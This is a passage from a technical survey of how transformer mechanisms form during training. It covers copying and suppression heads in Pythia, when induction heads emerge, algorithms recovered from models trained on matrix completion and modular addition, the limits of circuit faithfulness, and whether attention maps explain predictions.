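Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 0.363, so the early head was not simply producing the right output at too small a scale.

Transplanting one head had more effect here than transplanting all the attention weights did in the matrix model, where the masked error stayed at its plateau level. The two transplants differ in several ways, but one possible reason is that early Pythia was closer to a solution. It could already copy names, and its hidden states encoded which name was repeated.

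The mature model still copies, since "Mary" is also a word from the sentence. In the 410-million-parameter model, the transplant closed 88% of the gap when it also included the final weights of eight heads that promote the correct name. The model seems to recover by both supporting the correct name more strongly and suppressing the other.

### GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

The second "John" at first hurts the model's predictions, but the model later depends on it. Dahiya and Blondin showed this by replacing the hidden state there, in a few of the earlier layers, with a random vector of the same length. This improved the 160-million-parameter model's logit difference by 0.92 at the low point but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training.

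They found a similar reversal in OLMo-1B when they replaced hidden states with ones from sentences without a repeated name, rather than with random vectors. At the early checkpoint, where accuracy was 0.437, the replacement increased the logit difference by only 0.045. In the finished model, it reduced the difference by 5.14.

In two separately trained GPT-2 models, replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without repetition improved the logit difference by 1.12 and 1.47 at step 1,500, but reduced it by 4.08 and 4.61 at the end of training. The head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500. The order of events was therefore the same in both models, although the suppressing head was different.

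Other tasks gave mixed results. When a model had to recall the capital of one country after reading about another, accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.083, then rose to 0.917. A subject-verb agreement test like the one on the second "John" showed no reversal.

Dahiya and Blondin claim the full account of copying followed by suppression only for the three Pythia models. They also note that all their models are fairly small, the tasks are artificial, and the released checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart. They do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once the model has a copied name to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

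Ten tiny transformers were trained on sequences of three symbols, where the answer was usually the last symbol. In 2 to 10% of cases, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance during training. This is some evidence that data with a common copying rule and a rare exception can be enough to produce such a dip. It is unknown whether ordinary text does so in the same way.

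### The same ability at different times

The dip recurred in every run, but the training step at which a model can produce the right answer varies a great deal. Baherwani and colleagues tested four abilities in ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes: repeating a string of numbers, completing a split word seen earlier in the text ("atten" and "tion"), continuing a numbered list, and the task with Mary and John. They counted an ability as present once the right token was the model's top prediction. Larger models learned each task earlier on average.

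Baherwani and colleagues found that many runs at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) never learned to complete the Mary and John sentence correctly. Dahiya and Blondin report almost perfect accuracy for a model with 160 million parameters. The results are compatible because Dahiya and Blondin only checked which of two names scored higher, while Baherwani and colleagues required "Mary" to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

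Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the jump in an ability by copying 16 heads' attention maps into the previous checkpoint. What this result means depends on how they chose the heads, which they did separately for each prompt:

1. They copied in one head's later map at a time, leaving its value vectors unchanged, and noted how much this raised the probability of the right token.
2. They discarded every head whose attention to the first token had increased from all positions, since such heads were turning into attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text says.
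3. They kept the 16 remaining heads with the largest effects.

Many of the heads with large effects were attention sinks, especially at early checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues removed these sinks to focus on heads with patterns they could interpret, so the remaining heads have readable patterns partly because of this selection.

A different prompt for the same task gives a partly different list of heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts for the number-string task shared 6 of their 16 heads on average, ranging from 2 to 10 in individual runs, where chance would give between one and two. The models also began answering different prompts correctly at different training steps, so even "repeating a string" may not be a single ability that a model acquires all at once.

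Attention to a name can make the model more or less likely to predict that name, depending on what the head does with it. For the sentence with Mary and John, Baherwani and colleagues show one head whose attention from the final position moves from "John" to "Mary" as the ability appears, which looks like a wrong choice being corrected. The suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin traced changes in the opposite way, attending almost entirely to "John" once the model answers correctly.

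### When copying is the new ability

In the best-known sudden change in language models, the model learns to copy. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", a good guess for the next word is "Lovelace". An induction head makes this guess, but it needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" now holds the information that "Ada" preceded it.
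2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a position with that record, attends to "Lovelace" and raises its probability.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a match-and-copy operation. It works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In language models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and over a short period, which showed up as a bump in the training loss. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, which becomes more negative as a model gains more from context.

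When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the timing of this improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads also removed much of the benefit of context. For large models, the researchers had mainly correlations, and they described their evidence as medium in strength.

Later work separates two abilities that are both called in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 language models ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new case. If the task is to give the opposite of a word, the answer usually isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

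Disabling function-vector heads greatly lowered accuracy on the new cases. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered it no more than disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

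Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training, while no head changed in the other direction. This is probably the closest parallel in language models to a change from copying to inference. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying makes the more abstract mechanism easier to learn, but the order of events alone can't establish this. A better test would be to suppress induction heads during training, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's syntactic heads, and see whether function-vector heads still form.

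### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the step $U$ at which induction heads start to form. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence,

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

The formula gives about step 390 for Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed timing across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

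The formula does not include model size, and repeated runs with different random seeds gave similar timings. This seems to conflict with the findings of Baherwani and colleagues, whose timings were scattered and whose larger models succeeded earlier. But a head can start attending to the right token well before that token becomes the model's top prediction, and Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly later than the attention score. Other parts of the model, which do depend on size and seed, may determine the length of this delay.

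The exponent on batch size suggests that when the heads appear depends on more than the number of examples seen. With batches four times as large, the formula gives about 40% fewer steps, whereas the reduction would be 75% if only the number of examples mattered. Larger batches therefore make the heads appear after fewer steps but more text.

Induction heads also depend on the training text. None formed in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. When more of the training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens, the heads became stronger but did not start forming significantly earlier.

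In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. A head counted if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as a uniform baseline would. The last column shows the number of heads in both the earliest and the final set, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets.

| Model | Tokens in full training | Tokens by which three heads counted | Overlap of earliest and final sets |
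| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | About 6 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 23 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,117 billion | 20 billion or earlier | 0.29 |

These dates are upper limits, because Xu examined at most ten checkpoints per model. The Pythia figure is probably too late, since in a separate test a head was well above the threshold by step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The OLMoE figure of 20 billion tokens is the position of its first available checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues expected induction heads in the OLMo models to form before about 4 billion tokens. Part of the difference may arise because they date the first rise in attention, while Xu requires several strong heads.

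The models keep the ability to copy, but many of the heads behind it change. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE fell from about 160 times the baseline to 3 times or less. In OLMo, new heads joined and none dropped out. There was only one run of each model, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

Xu then disabled some of the heads that had lost the pattern. Three former induction heads in Pythia had become attention sinks, and disabling them at the end of training made no difference. One in OLMoE had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which still helps find what came next. Disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large part of the 4 to 5% that the models scored on this artificial test. A head can therefore still contribute to induction after it loses the induction pattern.

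Pythia 1B shows a similar change for grammar. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the model learns subject-verb agreement early, but the head that mainly carries the subject's number changes from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13.

### Four kinds of copying

The word "copying" refers to different operations in these studies, and a fourth experiment adds another. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers learned to predict sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Their predictions were uniform at first, then were based on how often each symbol had occurred so far, and later switched abruptly to being based on how often each symbol had followed the current one.

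Suppose the sequence so far is A B B A B B A. Counting symbols gives B a probability of 4/7. Looking at what followed A gives B a probability of 1, because B came next both times. The second method uses an induction head, but it computes a statistical estimate, so copying and inferring are not clearly distinct in this task.

| Case | What the model copies | Does attention have to fetch it? | Effect on the right answer |
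| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix model on its plateau | The number at the same position | No | Correct for observed entries, no effect on masked ones |
| Early Pythia with two names | Names from earlier in the sentence, especially the repeated one | Yes | Favours the wrong name |
| Induction head | The token that followed the current one last time | Yes | Often correct in repetitive text |
| Statistical induction head | An average over everything that followed the current symbol | Yes | Close to the best possible prediction |

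Pythia's preference for "John" early in training resembles the symbol-counting stage. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, and at its low point the 160-million-parameter model gave "John" about twice as much probability as "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether the model counts, so the match may be a coincidence.

In Pythia, the copied name competes with the right answer at the position where the model has to respond, so better copying pushes accuracy below chance. Copying doesn't lower the matrix model's accuracy in this way. Both models later start using relations between items, but Pythia has to learn to favor the right answer over the copied name, while the matrix model only has to replace a default guess.

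## Has anyone recovered the algorithm the model learned?

Nobody has recovered the algorithm the matrix model uses to compute missing entries, and Gopalani and colleagues leave this to future work. But researchers have extracted explicit algorithms from two simpler transformers.

A recovered algorithm should predict the model's outputs, including its mistakes. All correct methods give the same answer when the visible entries determine the missing one, so the model's mistakes are needed to tell them apart. The algorithm's steps should also correspond to parts of the network, so that changing a part has the effect the algorithm predicts. These conditions make a proposed algorithm falsifiable, and Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims.

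### Nuclear norm minimisation

Gopalani and colleagues tested the matrix model against one standard algorithm. Minimising the rank of a matrix directly is difficult because rank changes only in whole steps. Nuclear norm minimisation replaces the rank with the sum of the singular values $\sigma_k$, which are the strengths of the patterns in the singular value decomposition:

$$\min_Z \ \sum_k \sigma_k(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z_{ij} = X_{ij} \ \text{ for all } (i,j) \in \Omega.$$

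The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and minimizing their sum tends to push some of them to zero. The sum is also convex, so a solver can find its minimum reliably.

The method doesn't always find the matrix of lowest rank. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

Filling the gap with 4 gives a rank-1 matrix with singular values 5 and 0, which sum to 5. Filling it with 1 gives a rank-2 matrix with singular values 3 and 1, which sum to 4. This is the smallest possible sum, so nuclear norm minimisation fills the gap with 1.

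Gopalani and colleagues found that the model had a lower error than this method and produced completed matrices with a larger nuclear norm. They also tried a regularised version, which allows small errors on the observed entries and adds $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm as a penalty. The table compares three of their five settings with the model's errors after the drop.

| Method | Observed error | Masked error | Total error |
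| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regularised, $\lambda = 0.0005$ | 0.00001 | 0.0407 | 0.0122 |
| Regularised, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.00004 | 0.0405 | 0.0121 |
| Regularised, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 0.0008 | 0.0434 | 0.0135 |
| Trained model | 0.00009 | 0.0128 | 0.004 |

The model's masked error is less than a third of the best regularised result, so the model can't be doing nuclear norm minimisation. The larger nuclear norm of its output adds little evidence, because minimisation by definition finds the smallest nuclear norm among matrices that match the observed entries, and almost any other algorithm would also give a larger one.

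Many other candidates remain. *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) describes alternating minimisation, which writes the matrix as a product of two factors and solves for each in turn while holding the other fixed. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) uses a method that repeatedly reduces its current estimate to the chosen rank and then restores the observed entries. Both methods require the rank as an input, which would make them fairer comparisons for a model trained only on rank-2 matrices, but Gopalani and colleagues tested neither.

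### Why the model has an advantage

It is unsurprising that the model beats a general method on the kind of matrix it trained on. As Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, explain, the ideal predictor under squared error is the posterior mean. For a missing matrix entry this is

$$\hat X_{ij} = E[X_{ij} \mid \text{observed entries}],$$

the average over all the matrices that could have produced the observed entries, weighted by their probability. No other predictor has a lower expected error on the training distribution. The matrix model can learn that the rank is always 2 and that the underlying factors lie between −1 and 1, whereas nuclear norm minimisation uses neither fact. Saha and colleagues make a similar point about MatrixFormer, which learns its assumptions from its training matrices.

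Panwar and colleagues compared transformers with the posterior mean on a task where the models had to infer a linear function of ten inputs from examples. The function's weights were drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions. The transformer's error almost exactly matched that of the posterior mean after each number of examples. The researchers also solved for the weights implied by the transformer's predictions on 20 new inputs, and these almost exactly matched the posterior mean's weights.

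We would learn far more about the matrix model by applying the same kind of test to each entry than by comparing average errors. But even a perfect match would show only which function the model computes, not how it computes it, because many procedures can compute or approximate a posterior mean.

The model seems to lose much of its advantage on matrices unlike those in training. Its clear lead over nuclear norm minimisation disappeared when the number of rows or columns changed, and Gopalani and colleagues found the same when they changed the rank. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from the training distribution, but similar average errors don't mean that the two methods give the same answers. The test on higher ranks is also weak, because a 7 by 7 matrix of rank 3 has 33 degrees of freedom, and any method would struggle with about 34 visible entries.

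Gopalani and colleagues give no nuclear norm results for the rank-2 matrices with normal and Laplace factors, so it is unclear whether the model kept its advantage on those matrices.

### How much of the remaining error is avoidable?

As Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues point out, a row with fewer visible entries than the rank cannot be completed. In the matrix experiment each entry is visible with probability 0.7, and the chance that a row of seven has no visible entries or only one is

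$$0.3^7 + 7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^6 = 0.0002 + 0.0036 \approx 0.0038,$$

or about 0.38%. The same is true of columns. With seven rows and seven columns, about 5% of matrices contain at least one such row or column.

These rows and columns have more gaps than usual, so they contain a larger share of the masked entries. For a given masked entry, the chance that at most one of the other six entries in its row is visible is

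$$0.3^6 + 6 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.011.$$

Counting columns as well brings the affected share of masked entries to 2%, the figure used in the earlier estimate that such gaps could explain a third of the masked error. The unavoidable part of the error is somewhat smaller, because a single visible entry still gives some information about the rest of its row, which a good method would use.

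Other gaps can also be impossible to fill. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues show that a column with exactly two visible entries can be completed if the other columns determine the two-dimensional space that all the columns lie in, but it doesn't help determine that space. For a 7 by 7 matrix, describing the space takes ten numbers, and each visible entry beyond the second in a column supplies one constraint on them. The first two entries in each of the seven columns supply none, so the roughly 34 visible entries give about 20 constraints, about twice the minimum. But some constraints can be redundant if the entries are badly placed.

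Rounding also adds error. The determinant formula for a missing entry uses the inverse of a 2 by 2 matrix. When that matrix is nearly singular, rounding errors of up to 0.005 in the visible entries can cause a much larger error in the answer.

Measuring the model's error separately on determined and undetermined gaps would show how much room it has to improve. The undetermined gaps would also help identify its algorithm, because methods that agree on every determined gap can guess quite differently on the others.

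### An update rule inside a linear transformer

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, extracted an algorithm from transformers trained on a tidier version of matrix completion. In their task, the missing entries always form one block, $D$, in the same corner:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} A & C \\ B & D \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the standard setup, $A$ is 18 by 18, $D$ is 2 by 2, and the matrix has rank 10 before any noise. If $A$ has the same rank as the whole matrix, then $D = BA^{+}C$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$ (its ordinary inverse when it has one). The formula for a missing entry of a rank-2 matrix is the special case where $A$ is 2 by 2. The transformer has to learn its own way of computing $D$ by training on about 20 million matrices.

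To extract the algorithm from the version with no restrictions on computation or communication, Lutz and colleagues simplified the trained weights in stages:

1. They reduced the number of heads per layer from eight to one, which barely changed the error.
2. They multiplied the query and key matrices together, and did the same with the value and output matrices. They then set small entries of these products to zero and grouped the rest into a few shared values, while checking that the predictions stayed accurate.
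3. Both products were now nearly diagonal, which left three numbers per layer. These numbers varied from layer to layer in proportion to a simple function of the size of $A$.
4. They substituted the simplified weights into the formula for an attention layer and read off what the layer does to each block.

The result is the following rule, which each layer applies once:

$$\begin{aligned} A &\leftarrow A - \eta\rho\, AA^\top A, &\qquad C &\leftarrow C - \gamma\rho\, AA^\top C,\\ B &\leftarrow B - \eta\rho\, BA^\top A, &\qquad D &\leftarrow D - \gamma\rho\, BA^\top C. \end{aligned}$$

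Here $\rho$ is 1 divided by the square of the largest singular value of $A$, and $D$ starts at 0. In the trained models $\eta$ was about 1 and $\gamma$ about 1.9.

To see why this works, suppose some matrix $W$ turns the top blocks into the bottom ones, so that $B = WA$ and the true $D$ is $WC$. Each step adds some amount to $C$ and $W$ times that amount to $D$. By the time $C$ reaches zero, $D$ has changed by $-WC$, where $C$ is the original block. This is the right answer with its sign reversed, so one has to flip the sign at the end. For example, if $A = 2$, $B = 3$ and $C = 4$, the missing number is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$. With $\gamma = 1$, one step takes $C$ to 0 and $D$ to −6.

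The updates to $A$ and $B$ speed this up by shrinking the large singular values of $A$ more than the small ones, so $C$ can shrink at a similar rate in every direction. With $\eta = 1/3$, singular values of 1 and 0.1 become about 0.67 and 0.1 after one step, which reduces their ratio from 10 to 6.7. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of this ratio, whereas for gradient descent it grows with the ratio's square.

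The rule also nearly meets the requirement that an algorithm predict a model's errors. Its mean squared difference from the transformer's internal values was below 0.0006 at every layer. Replacing the learned layer-by-layer numbers with the simple formula introduced a squared prediction error of about 0.00035, while the transformer's own error was about 0.001. The rule therefore matches the transformer's predictions more closely than a perfect solver would. Lutz and colleagues found the same weight patterns in ten training runs. They also found a version of the rule when they limited the size of the attention matrices or split the data between heads.

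Several simplifications made this possible. The transformer has no softmax and no MLPs, so each layer is a short matrix formula. It receives the numbers directly, while the matrix model has to learn the meanings of about 400 arbitrary tokens. A fixed mask also prevents the incomplete columns from influencing the complete ones, and the gaps are always in the same place. For the matrix model, the pattern of gaps changes each time, so it can't rely on one complete block in a known place. Gopalani and colleagues leave open whether the matrix model also refines its answers by a repeated update.

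### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered an algorithm from a transformer that does have a softmax and an MLP. It was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The model groks, getting the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The algorithm treats each number as a rotation. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The steps are:

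1. The embeddings represent $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, where $x$ is $w_k a$ and $y$ is $w_k b$.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several values of $k$.

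Adding a multiple of 113 doesn't change the angle of a rotation, so 100 + 50 = 150 ends at the same angle as 37, the right answer, where every cosine equals 1. With a single value of $k$, the closest wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998, so the model combines five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves tend to cancel at wrong answers.

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by examining the model's weights and then by changing its activations. The matrix that maps the MLP's output to the scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

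This is strong evidence for how the model gets its answers right, but it explains the model's remaining errors less well, because the idealised version performs better than the model. The formula for the scores explains 95% of their variance, and the other 5% evidently hurts performance slightly.

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could follow its formation with two progress measures. Restricted loss measures how well the algorithm works alone, by keeping only the five frequencies in the model's scores. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures how well the model can still answer the training pairs.

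| Training passes | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The model first memorises, then builds the trigonometric mechanism while its performance on unseen pairs stays flat. The sudden improvement comes when weight decay removes the memorised solution, which can't happen in the matrix model. Although Nanda and colleagues had recovered the algorithm, they could not use their measures to predict when the improvement would come.

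Later work shows that finding the algorithm can depend on the choice of mathematical description. Earlier researchers had found no sparse set of frequencies in models trained on modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their use of the Fourier transform suited to addition. Under the transform suited to multiplication, the embeddings are sparse, and the model turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Similarly, the singular-vector probe of the matrix model may have failed because it tested for the right information in the wrong form.

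Models can also learn different algorithms for the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can learn modular addition by a method that doesn't depend on these identities.

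### How a wrong circuit can score well

In larger models, researchers usually look for a circuit instead of a complete algorithm. They keep a chosen set of components and connections, replace the signals from everything else with zeros, averages or signals from another input, and measure how closely the output still matches the intact model's. This measure is called faithfulness.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out a weakness in this test. The components that remain receive unusual inputs from the replaced parts, so a circuit may score well because it copes with those inputs, even if another circuit is closer to what the intact model does. To measure the problem, they compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the intact model's answers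 on new prompts. (For one task, they used the share of valid answers instead.)

They first made small and large changes to known circuits. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, ranking the altered circuits by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when the replacements came from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were zeros. In small models whose mechanism was known in advance, some altered circuits scored higher than the true one. For circuits that four automatic search methods found in pretrained language models, between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs were in the wrong order with replacements from other prompts.

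Most of these mistakes were small. When the replacements came from other prompts, the median loss among misranked pairs of altered circuits in pretrained models was one percentage point of agreement, and 333 of 2,879 cases lost five points or more. Some misranking is inevitable because faithfulness compares whole probability distributions, while agreement depends only on the chosen answer.

To test whether the replaced signals were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which made success more likely, but counted a set only if it also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

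Checking that a circuit agrees with the intact model tests only its behaviour, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can pass this test without being the true mechanism. The same limit would apply to a circuit proposed for the matrix model. Suppose someone kept its 15 mask-ignoring and input-processing heads, made the other 17 uniform, and found that the masked error stayed low. That would show that the 15 heads are enough under those conditions, but not what they compute from the entries they attend to. Lutz and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues have better evidence of mechanism because they worked out the computation from the weights and then checked it against the model's internal values.

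## What can snapshots of a model fail to show?

Few studies reconstruct a model's whole computation. Most compare attention maps, ablations or probes at a handful of checkpoints and infer from the differences what the model learned in between. These inferences can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

### Solving a task with uninformative attention

A transformer can be trained to read strings of brackets, such as "[ ( [ ]", and predict what may come next. The brackets must nest properly (a set of such strings is called a Dyck language). In this example, any opening bracket could come next, but the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The textbook method is to keep a stack of the brackets still open and check the top one. A transformer that worked this way might attend from each position to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention heads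 that do this.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task by attending equally to every position so far. Its attention maps then contain no trace of the nesting. For "[ ( [ ]" the construction works as follows:

1. The first layer averages over all the brackets up to each position, which is enough to work out how many are opening and how many are closing. (A special starting token, which always occurs once, lets the model convert averages back into counts.) The difference is the nesting depth, which is 1, 2, 3 and 2 at the four positions.
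2. In the second layer, each bracket contributes a vector that depends on its type and level. Let $s_k$ stand for a square bracket at level $k$ and $r_k$ for a round one. Opening brackets contribute these vectors and closing brackets contribute their negatives, so the total is $s_1 + r_2 + s_3 - s_3 = s_1 + r_2$.
3. The matched pair has cancelled, and only the two open brackets remain. The current depth is 2, so the MLP looks up the level-2 part of the sum, finds a round bracket and allows ")".

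A pair of brackets can cancel even when attention isn't uniform. Suppose the opening bracket's attention score is higher than its closing partner's by $a$. The softmax then gives the opening bracket $e^a$ times as much weight, but the pair still cancels if the closing bracket's value vector is $e^a$ times as long, provided $a$ is the same whichever closing bracket the model is attending from. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a perfect model of this kind must have such a balance, and a great many attention maps satisfy it.

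Training also produces a variety of maps. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their maps did not look like a stack. Across 40 random starting points, the squared difference between two models' maps for the same string averaged about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. When they restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so the variety depends on how constrained the rest of the model is.

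An attention map with a clear pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and it reached over 90% accuracy with a head that attended to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The model could copy without attention, as the matrix model does during its plateau.

Making the matrix model's attention uniform after training destroyed its ability to fill in missing numbers, so that particular model needs selective attention, but the task itself may not require it. In principle, a model could encode each entry together with its position, add up all 49 vectors with uniform attention, and use its MLPs to compute the missing numbers from the total. Nobody has reported training the matrix model with uniform attention from the start.

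### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued over a related question in 2019, mostly about recurrent networks, which read text word by word. These networks used a single attention layer to combine their hidden states into one prediction. People often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

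In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The rankings agreed only weakly. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

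Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of a trained network and held everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction for this review by only 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On two sets of news texts, networks trained with uniform attention scored within 0.01 of normal ones, so it is no surprise that other weights gave the same answers.

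Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's examples. They then gave various attention weights to a simple model that sees each word on its own, to test whether the weights pick out useful words. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

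| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were far more useful than the alternative ones, so they were not arbitrary. But Jain and Wallace were right that a heat map does not identify the one reason for a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, given their own results, anyone who expects it to should be cautious. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) adds that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure this.

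Jain and Wallace suggest that the trouble comes from hidden states, which mix information from many words before those states reach the attention layer. A transformer's hidden states are also mixed after its first layer. When a layer-3 head in the matrix model attends to one entry's position, it also receives any information that position has collected from the rest of the table.

### Two checkpoints and the history between them

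Gopalani and colleagues write that the matrix model's attention heads change during the sudden drop, but they show attention maps only from steps 4,000 and 50,000. The row and column patterns could have formed at the drop, begun earlier, or sharpened long after the model could fill in missing entries.

The model's copies were more exact at step 14,000 than at step 4,000, but had become less exact by step 50,000. They were still more exact than at step 4,000, so someone comparing only the two main checkpoints, steps 4,000 and 50,000, would wrongly infer a steady improvement and miss the later decline.

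Public checkpoints of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from then on. Training for 1,000 steps covers about 2.1 billion tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. At Pythia's 1,000-step spacing, a window of that length would contain one or two checkpoints.

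To address this, Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained Pythia model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip in accuracy. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. With the usual spacing, they would have placed the low point at step 2,000 or 3,000, and they could have missed a dip that lasted only a few hundred steps.

### Choosing components in hindsight

Researchers often study how a mechanism forms by finding its components in the finished model and tracing them back through earlier checkpoints. This shows how the surviving components developed, but it can miss components that mattered only for part of training.

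In Pythia, for example, searching the finished model finds the head that suppresses the repeated name, but that head does almost nothing at the low point of the dip. Dahiya and Blondin found the copying heads behind the wrong preference only because they also searched at the low point. No one has done a similar search on the matrix model. Gopalani and colleagues defined all their groups of heads from step 50,000, so a head that helped during the drop and later lost its role would not be in any group.

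Choosing a checkpoint in hindsight can also distort a result. The lowest point of a noisy curve is partly low by chance, so it probably exaggerates the drop. Dahiya and Blondin therefore chose the low point using one set of names and measured accuracy there using another. They got the same checkpoint. Accuracy there was still only 34.2% with new names and new sentence templates, compared with 31.7% on the original sentences.

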